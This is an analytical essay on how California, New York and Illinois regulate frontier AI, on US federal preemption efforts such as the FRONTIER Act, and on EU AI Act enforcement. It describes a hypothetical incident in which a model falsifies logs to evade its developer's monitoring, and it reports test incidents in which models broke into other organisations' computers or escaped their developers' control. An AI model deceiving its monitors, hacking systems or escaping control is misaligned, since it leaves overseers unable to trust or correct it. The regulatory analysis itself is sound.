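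The companies did not get everything they wanted, however. Shen and Lim report in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that they were divided over SB 53, with Anthropic an early supporter. Campaigners lobbied too, and an analysis published by the California Legislature names three advocacy groups as the source of the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Illinois has audits, so the industry was not able to remove them everywhere. The record does not support even a best guess, but it is consistent with experts and campaigners supplying most of the ideas and companies having a large say in which of them became compulsory.

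Illinois requires audits, which California and New York declined to do, but comparing the states will not show how well audits work, because the same developers operate in all three and there will be no unaudited group. If a developer improves its controls to satisfy an auditor in Illinois, people in California benefit too, and California's legislature has less reason to take the political risk of requiring audits itself. Researchers could compare the years before and after 2028, although much else about AI will have changed.

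Lawyers who advise companies disagree about how uniform the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model, whereas Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. The duties look similar across the states, but the differences are easier to see when a developer has to report an incident.

### One incident, four reports

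Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue offers its model in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, its engineers find that the model has been falsifying logs during internal work to evade the company's monitoring. They conclude that this makes a catastrophe materially more likely, although nobody has been harmed. This is a critical safety incident under all three laws, and the developer must file four reports.

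| Recipient | Deadline | What the report adds |
|---|---|---|
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m., Thursday 9 March | Early notice to a regulator that can make rules requiring more |
| Illinois' Emergency Management Agency | 9 a.m., Thursday 9 March | Little beyond New York's report |
| Illinois' Attorney General | 9 a.m., Thursday 9 March | The same facts, sent directly to the official who can sue |
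| California's Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 21 March | Possibly the results of 12 more days of investigation |

If the developer discovered an imminent danger to life, it would also have to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The three laws word this requirement identically and none names the authority, so one call might satisfy them all.

Most of the work is the same for each report. The developer gives the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. Because the definitions match, its lawyers need to decide only once whether an event qualifies, and sending the result to four offices adds little expense. Larger expenses could come later if each office asks its own questions or if officials in different states interpret the shared definition differently.

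The reporting periods can also start at different times. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. A company that is still unsure what happened may therefore have to report to New York and Illinois before California's period has begun.

All four offices depend on the developer's account, so they would all miss anything it left out. The extra offices are more useful as backups if one overlooks the report or decides not to act, though less so if they don't communicate. New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", which seems to include those of other US states. The California and Illinois acts mention the federal government and state agencies, which probably means their own.

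Regulators could learn something new from the next Illinois audit. The auditor may read unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the developer's framework, including its incident-response procedures. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so officials in California and New York can read them too.

The audit has limits. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither can have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor also checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

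If the developer told nobody about the incident, and each state counted this as one first violation, the three attorneys general could together recover at most $3 million, or 0.03% of the company's revenue. The company would probably worry more about bad publicity. None of the acts expressly empowers officials to make a developer withdraw a dangerous model.

### When a federal rule is enough

Shen and Lim report that Anthropic preferred a consistent federal approach even while it supported SB 53. According to the Daily Herald, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker also said Congress should pass similar legislation, but blamed "special interests" for its failure to do so.

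A developer cannot satisfy any of the three laws by reporting to another US state, but each law has a clause that lets a federal rule replace some or all of its requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rule no longer has to report incidents separately to California.

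New York's clause is similar, except that the developer must send the state a copy of every incident report when it sends the original to the federal authorities. Illinois goes further by letting a designated federal rule replace the entire act, but only if that rule requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to Illinois' own, or stricter. A federal rule without audits could therefore satisfy California and New York but leave the Illinois act fully in force.

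Suppose all three states accepted the same federal rule before the incident in March 2028. The developer would have to send a federal agency one report and New York a copy, instead of filing four reports. The reduction would be modest, and California and Illinois would depend on the federal agency to tell them what had happened.

Under these clauses, a developer that opts for the federal rule and then breaks it also breaks the state law, so a state attorney general could sue even if federal officials did nothing. Because the clauses also cover guidance documents, a state could enforce otherwise non-binding federal advice against a developer that had chosen to rely on it.

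In principle, a state could accept foreign rules in the same way. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat developers as meeting one of the bill's requirements if they agreed to follow the safety and security rules adopted under the EU AI Act. SB 315 has no such clause.

All of this is voluntary on the states' part, unlike preemption by Congress.

### SB 53 in its first year

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the dispute. In May OpenAI had published a framework promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June,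 the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, a separate internal policy, and said the document published in May explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

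The Midas Project seems to have the stronger argument, at least on loss of control. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework and to publish summaries of the assessments that the framework calls for. OpenAI could plausibly say that its published ratings for cyberattacks serve the same purpose as the missing tiers. That defense is harder to make for loss of control, which has no rating at all. But the complaint is only an allegation, and OpenAI would face a penalty only if the Attorney General sued and a court agreed. If the court counted each release as one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million.

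The Midas Project made its case by comparing OpenAI's promises with the company's published reports, which required no access to OpenAI's computers. Transparency laws have the advantage of letting outsiders help detect violations. This works best for omissions, because a reader can see that a risk tier is missing but can't tell whether the company was honest about the tiers it published.

A complaint like this also gives developers a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that under SB 53 companies choose their own rules and then have to follow them. If OpenAI had promised only to consider the risk of losing control, it would have been much harder to accuse. New York's law may discourage such vague promises, because it requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and its new office can make rules to implement that requirement.

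*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, supports the basic approach of California's law, in which companies design their own precautions and public bodies check their claims. But it warns that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. California also has to settle several open questions, including how detailed a framework should be, which companies the law should cover, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

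The text of the law supports both warnings. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no right to inspect a model or a developer's logs. It may also receive few reports, because the law defines an incident narrowly. Developers must keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, which could help the Attorney General in a lawsuit but would do little to help an official determine whether a model is dangerous now.

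Better supervision would require people who understand frontier models, and few people do. The Carnegie report notes that one of its authors now works for California's Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, while one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. Officials who know the field can ask better questions. But if all three states recruit from the same small group as the companies, their officials may miss the same problems, and a third enforcer would then add less than it appears to.

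## The attempt to replace US state laws with one federal rule

Congress could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with a single statute, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. The statute could preempt state laws expressly, by naming the kinds it overrides. A court can also find implied preemption, for instance where a company cannot obey both laws at once or where a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one. Both kinds of preemption require a federal law, and Congress has not passed one for frontier AI, so the Trump administration has tried other means of getting rid of state rules.

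### What each federal step could do in law

In the summer of 2025, a Senate budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. If enacted, the moratorium would have had the force of federal law, which no later step has had. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 that December. He directed the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Secretary of Commerce to publish a list of state laws that conflict with national AI policy. States with such laws would lose some of their federal broadband money, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The money at risk is the part of a $42.5 billion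 programme meant for purposes other than building networks.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) describes the order as an attempt to establish federal supremacy over state AI regulation. An executive order cannot do that by itself, because it is an instruction from the president to the officials he supervises. Any power to bind a state legislature has to come from the Constitution or Congress. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote within days that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The task force can only ask a judge to strike a law down, and the judge would need a legal ground other than the order.

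In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The proposal did not change anyone's legal duties.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, went a little further on 1 July, voting 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's reply that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". A policy statement gives an agency's interpretation of the law, which courts can reject. The FTC's theory would also be hard to apply to the three frontier laws, because federal law contains little about catastrophic risk from AI that they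 could conflict with.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord that covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves. The accord is voluntary, so it does not override any state law, and an attorney general could not sue a company merely for breaking it.

### Colorado, Utah and the effect of a threat

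A lawsuit can weaken a state law even if the state would have won. The state has to pay for its defence, and companies have a reason to put off complying until they know the result. Legislators may decide that a milder law is better than years of uncertainty.

Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as who gets a job. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act. The legislature rewrote the act before any court had ruled, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law relies on notices, and EPIC said it drops "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reports.

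The Justice Department therefore got much of what a court victory would have given it without having to show that the original act was unlawful, and other states learned nothing about whether their own laws would survive. The suits may only have hastened the change, though, since Polis had already asked legislators to improve the act when he signed it in 2024.

In Utah the administration got the result it wanted without a lawsuit. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, had proposed HB 286, a frontier AI bill with the same computation threshold and 15-day deadline for incident reports as California's law. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White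 House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to reintroduce the bill.

Pressure failed elsewhere. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act three months after the executive order, and Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in July. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law despite a veto request from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. All three governors are Democrats with little reason to please the White House. Five cases are too few to be sure, but the threats seem to have worked best where state leaders already had doubts or belonged to the president's party.

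The threat to broadband money worsens the volunteer's dilemma by adding to what a US state risks by acting. If the loss of federal funds raised the cost of acting from 30% to 60% of the benefit, the chance that none of five US states passed a law would rise from 22% to 53%. The threat can deter states even if the administration never withholds any money, as long as legislators believe it might.

Funding threats can also provoke resistance. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

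### From a three-year freeze to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate models once they are in use (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The draft's audit and transparency requirements for large developers would also have expired after three years.

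The freeze would have reached well beyond catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said the freeze would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In a letter opposing the freeze, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use it in court to attack other state laws. Some Republicans in Congress also objected. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

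Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills. The frontier AI bill, H.R. 9925 (the FRONTIER Act), followed in July. It has three tiers of duties, and each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. The table is based on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
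| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether its precautions are adequate |

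The spending test would cover a company that trains very expensive models before it has much to sell. Such a company could hide a serious incident without owing a penalty under the state laws. The bill would make any frontier developer liable for up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. A company that concealed an incident for 30 days after the deadline could owe up to $30 million, compared with at most $3 million from the three US states together. The bill would also require the company to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt.

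Unlike Illinois auditors, the verification organisations would have to judge whether a developer's framework is good enough. They would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months, and would have 72 hours to refer any model they thought posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model's development or use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger. None of the three state laws gives officials this power. But the bill would also prevent any other federal body from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, even if the Secretary had wrongly decided not to act.

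The thresholds have a similar weakness, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise them but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to amend the act to cover those models.

### What Section 9(b) would take from US states

Section 9(b) would bar US states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. It would still allow state laws that apply to everyone, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors and conditions on what a state government buys. Trahan's office says the clause targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. But California could argue that the clause doesn't cover duties already in force, because they are not "new."

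It is also unclear whether California's whistleblower remedies would survive. They might, because whistleblower protection is not among the three areas. But if a court read "transparency" broadly enough to include these remedies, employees could lose protection they have now. The bill itself has no channel for employees to report violations, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*.

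The bill would take away much of the US states' power to make rules but leave them some power to enforce. The attorney general of any state, including states that have never passed an AI law, could opt in to receive developers' incident reports, and could then sue for the daily penalties or ask a court to order compliance. Fewer authorities would therefore write the rules, but the number able to enforce them could rise from three to more than fifty.

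Federal officials would have priority, however. If the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, a state's case would have to stop. It could resume if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could apparently end the state's case by suing and agreeing to a small penalty in a binding settlement. State attorneys general would therefore be a good backup if federal officials neglected enforcement, but a weaker one if those officials favoured a developer.

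### A stricter audit rule under a ceiling and a floor

The July version of Section 9(b) is a ceiling because it displaces stricter state rules as well as weaker ones. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would change it to floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand, and the federal rule would apply in states with weaker laws or none.

Suppose that Congress had enacted the bill's annual compliance audit, and that California decided one audit a year was too few and required large developers to hire an auditor every three months. The table leaves out the verification organisations, which only the largest developers would need.

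| | No federal law | Federal floor | Federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's audit every three months | Stands | Stands | Gives way |
| A weaker state rule, such as an audit every two years | Stands | Gives way | Gives way |
| A US state with no audit rule | No duty there | One audit a year | One audit a year |
| Minimum for a large developer operating in every US state | Four audits a year | Four audits a year | One audit a year |

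A developer that operates everywhere would have at least four audits a year under a federal floor, the same minimum as with no federal law. It might avoid some duplicate work if one of California's audits also met the federal and Illinois requirements. The floor would affect enforcement more, because it would add a federal authority and give attorneys general in other US states a rule to enforce.

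The ceiling would save the developer three audits a year. If annual audits turned out to miss serious problems, California could do nothing, and everyone would have to wait for the federal government to act. This is a strong objection to a ceiling in a field where nobody yet knows how well any kind of audit works.

A federal floor requires someone to decide whether state or federal law is more protective. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is weaker than the bill's 72 hours, but California's whistleblower remedies are stronger. A court that compared the laws provision by provision could keep California's remedies and displace its deadline, while one that compared them as a whole might keep or displace both. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, and her outline leaves open who would make the comparison. If courts make it, developers could spend years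 arguing about which rule binds them, as Clearview has in Britain.

### The case for one rule and the replies

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue, which he expects because businesses would adopt AI faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and Broadband Breakfast notes that no independent estimate supports it.

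Even if Wagener is right, his figure is a poor argument for the FRONTIER Act because it covers state AI laws in general. The bill would leave in place the rules most likely to slow adoption, which are those for businesses that use AI. How quickly OpenAI has to report an incident to Illinois, for example, is unlikely to affect a hospital's choice of scheduling software.

CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, tracked a different set of bills and found that about 9% passed, most of which concerned governments' own use of AI or public investment (*The State of State AI 2025*, 2025). Companies therefore have to follow fewer rules than the number of bills suggests, and frontier developers mainly face three similar laws.

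The better argument for national control is that one state's law can affect people in other states who had no vote on it. A developer trains a model once for the whole country, so a California rule about training also affects people in Texas. This argument would apply even if only one US state had a law. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer urged Congress in a 2025 essay to "get serious" about preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) cited them in a report and accepted that federal preemption could, in principle, spare small companies high compliance costs and make the rules clearer. The group opposed the preemption clauses in both the June draft and the July bill, so it objects to what Congress would put in place of the state laws.

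Preempting the frontier laws would do little for small companies, because the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a more convincing example at a conference on 1 December, when he pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. A company cannot easily satisfy both demands, but the FRONTIER Act would not solve this problem, because it leaves laws protecting minors in place.

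At the same event, Butler argued that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Courts could then use ordinary implied preemption to settle any direct conflicts. Fiefia called the US states "laboratories of democracy" and said of a three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). But he also thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is roughly what the FRONTIER Act is for.

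The argument that US states can serve as laboratories for policy is weaker for frontier AI than for deepfakes or fraud, because every state is dealing with the same few developers. A better reason to keep state laws is that Congress might replace them with a rule that federal officials fail to enforce. The July bill partly addresses this risk by letting state attorneys general sue. The June draft would have been riskier, because it would also have stopped states from regulating parts of AI development that it did not regulate itself.

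### The bill in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. After its introduction on 23 July, the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte then hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a full House vote in December.

The bill's prospects changed in November, when Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, effective in January. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan began to rewrite the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by 1 December. Besides the floor, her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human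 involvement.

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan's version would then need some Republican support, because ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. If Trump vetoed it, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. He has asked for a light national standard, which is nearly the opposite of a floor that preserves the stricter rules in California and Illinois.

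None of the three speakers at the December conference was confident that Congress would enact a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected Congress to act but doubted that the result would be comprehensive, and Butler did not expect a president to sign a bill in that time. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so a second attorney general will probably be enforcing a frontier AI law before Congress decides whether to allow it.

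## The EU AI Act: one enforcer for models, national enforcers for most systems

In 2024, the European Union settled who would enforce its AI rules, a question the US Congress is still debating for the United States. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission does this through its AI Office. Authorities in the 27 member countries enforce the rules for most AI systems, meaning the products that companies build with these models.

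### Who supervises what

Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on models, so a French or German regulator cannot fine OpenAI for breaking them. The original Article 75 already let the AI Office supervise products made by the same company as the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

In 2026 a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus moved more of this enforcement to the EU level. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, the AI Office now has exclusive authority over systems built by the provider of the underlying model or by a company in the same group. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates under the Digital Services Act (DSA). A new Article 75a lets it inspect the premises of the companies behind these systems and interview people there.

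The table gives an example of each case. The last row comes from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

| What the company or institution provides | Example | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | AI Office |
| A system built on the provider's own model | ChatGPT | AI Office |
| AI inside a very large platform or search engine | A shopping assistant on Zalando, a German online shop | AI Office |
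| A system built on another company's model | A German company's hiring tool that runs on an OpenAI model | National authority |
| A system used by an EU institution | A chatbot at the European Parliament | European Data Protection Supervisor |

One model can have two supervisors. If the German hiring tool unfairly rejected older applicants, the German authority could act against the tool's maker, but only the AI Office could take the matter up with OpenAI as the model's provider. A national authority that cannot get the information it needs about a model may ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The tool's maker can also complain directly to the AI Office.

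National authorities have had little of this work so far. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Omnibus also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission was already investigating X's chatbot Grok over such content under the DSA.

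### From a request to a fine

Enforcement usually begins with a request for information under Article 91. The Commission has to state the request's legal basis and purpose, list the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for misleading answers.

The Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of scientists. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lists what a developer may have to provide, including source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it and a way to change the state of the system during a test. Evaluators may receive all the access the developer's own employees have, and more.

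The Commission can make a developer switch off logs of what evaluators do, because the developer could otherwise learn which tests the Commission uses and prepare its next model for them. When hiring outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they worked for any model provider in the previous 12 months.

If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. A developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a provisional finding, before opening formal proceedings.

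Fines under Article 101 are the last step in enforcement. Before imposing one, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and any step it takes in the investigation interrupts that period. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether a developer neglects a safety duty, ignores a request or obstructs an evaluation, so hiding evidence does not lower the maximum fine it faces.

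For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine under the AI Act is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Suppose this developer could save €20 million by skipping a precaution that both laws require. A 5% chance of the maximum European fine has an expected cost of €30 million, which is more than the developer would save. In California, even if the developer were certain to be caught, it would still be about €19 million ahead after paying the penalty for one violation.

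That comparison overstates the EU's likely fines, because the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and most fines would probably be far below the maximum. But losing the European market could cost more than any fine. If a fifth of the developer's sales were in the EU, a ban would put €4 billion a year at risk.

The two laws also treat smaller developers differently. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the fixed €15 million is the higher of the two European limits. A start-up that trains a frontier model before it has many customers could therefore face a European fine equal to a large part of its income, while it might owe nothing under SB 53.

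### The first requests

Model providers have had to follow the rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to a European Commission notice, the AI Office used that year to discuss compliance with developers, most of which had signed a voluntary code of practice. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral among the signatories, but not Meta. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

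According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which must be too late because two news outlets reported the requests on 26 August.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives that number for the companies asked about copyright, which had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

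The Commission also sent questions about safety to some developers of the most advanced models, but it has not published how many. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She added that the Commission did not write to some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer that received no letter was complying well or had only been in contact with officials.

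It is less clear whether the recipients had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must not be misleading. Euractiv writes that companies have a legal duty to reply, but that the Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine a company for not replying. Mondaq mentions no second request for model providers. On Euractiv's account, a developer could gain some time by not replying in August, but would attract attention.

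On 9 October Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both American companies had admitted during the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the two companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it found insufficient.

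The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on Friday 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that developers do not always know what their own agents are doing.

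Her last point implies a limit to what a request for information can achieve. A fine for incomplete answers gives a company a reason to disclose what it knows, but a company cannot report an attack it has missed. The Commission could evaluate the models itself, but by early December it had sent only written questions.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. No developer has yet received a fine under the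 Act's rules for models.

### Why the legislators chose one enforcer

One of the Act's recitals justifies central supervision of models as a way to make the best use of expertise at EU level. Legislators had already watched national regulators enforce the GDPR against large technology companies for several years, though the recital does not mention that law.

Under the GDPR's lead-authority rule, a company that operates in several EU countries answers mainly to the regulator in the country of its main European establishment. Regulators elsewhere can object to a draft decision, and if they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute. Clearview had no European establishment and therefore no lead authority, so national regulators pursued it separately.

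Under the GDPR, Ireland is the lead authority for many of the largest American technology companies, which have their European headquarters in Dublin. OpenAI and Anthropic now have offices there. If the AI Act had copied the GDPR, Ireland, a country of about five million people, would have supervised most of the American frontier developers. France would have supervised Mistral, its leading developer. In 2023, the French, German and Italian governments had argued that model developers should regulate themselves.

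Complaints about Google, Facebook and Instagram show how much the lead authority can matter. The privacy group noyb filed them in May 2018, on the day the GDPR took effect. The French regulator found that Google had no main establishment in the EU at the time, took the case itself and fined the company €50 million within eight months. The Facebook and Instagram complaints went to Ireland, which announced its fines in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the filing. The cases were not identical, and France did not have to negotiate its decision with other regulators.

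Other regulators also thought Ireland too lenient. Ireland first proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for telling users too little about how it used their data. After several countries objected, the EDPB made Ireland reconsider, and the fine rose to €225 million in 2021. Ireland's draft decision on Meta's transfers of data to the United States included no fine, but the final decision, in 2023, imposed one of €1.2 billion.

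These disputes support the case for centralisation because they took time and exposed a weak national regulator, but the success of the objections counts against it. If Ireland had decided alone, WhatsApp's fine would probably have been a fifth as large. Ireland has not always been lenient, however, and has imposed large fines since then, though it has collected little of the money.

The Commission is not reliably faster either. It opened a competition case against Google over its shopping service in 2010, imposed a fine of €2.4 billion in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. A central enforcer avoids negotiations between national regulators, but a rich company can still spend years in court.

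### The price of relying on the Commission

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people a few weeks later, so the two figures may describe slightly different groups.

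Either number is small for the job. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. But the shortage is also the best practical argument for centralisation. If the EU divided 40 specialists equally among 27 countries, each country would have one or two, and none could test a frontier model. In this respect, the AI Office is like the crime laboratories in Ostrom's studies of policing.

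The office can get outside help from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, who can alert it to systemic risks and advise on how to evaluate models. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic has also offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. The panel gives the office better advice, but part-time advisers cannot replace full-time staff who read logs.

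Political pressure is harder to fix by hiring. The Commission enforces the AI Act and also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so a foreign government that dislikes an investigation can threaten something else the Commission wants. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and he threatened a trade investigation when the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September 2025. Bloomberg warns that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension.

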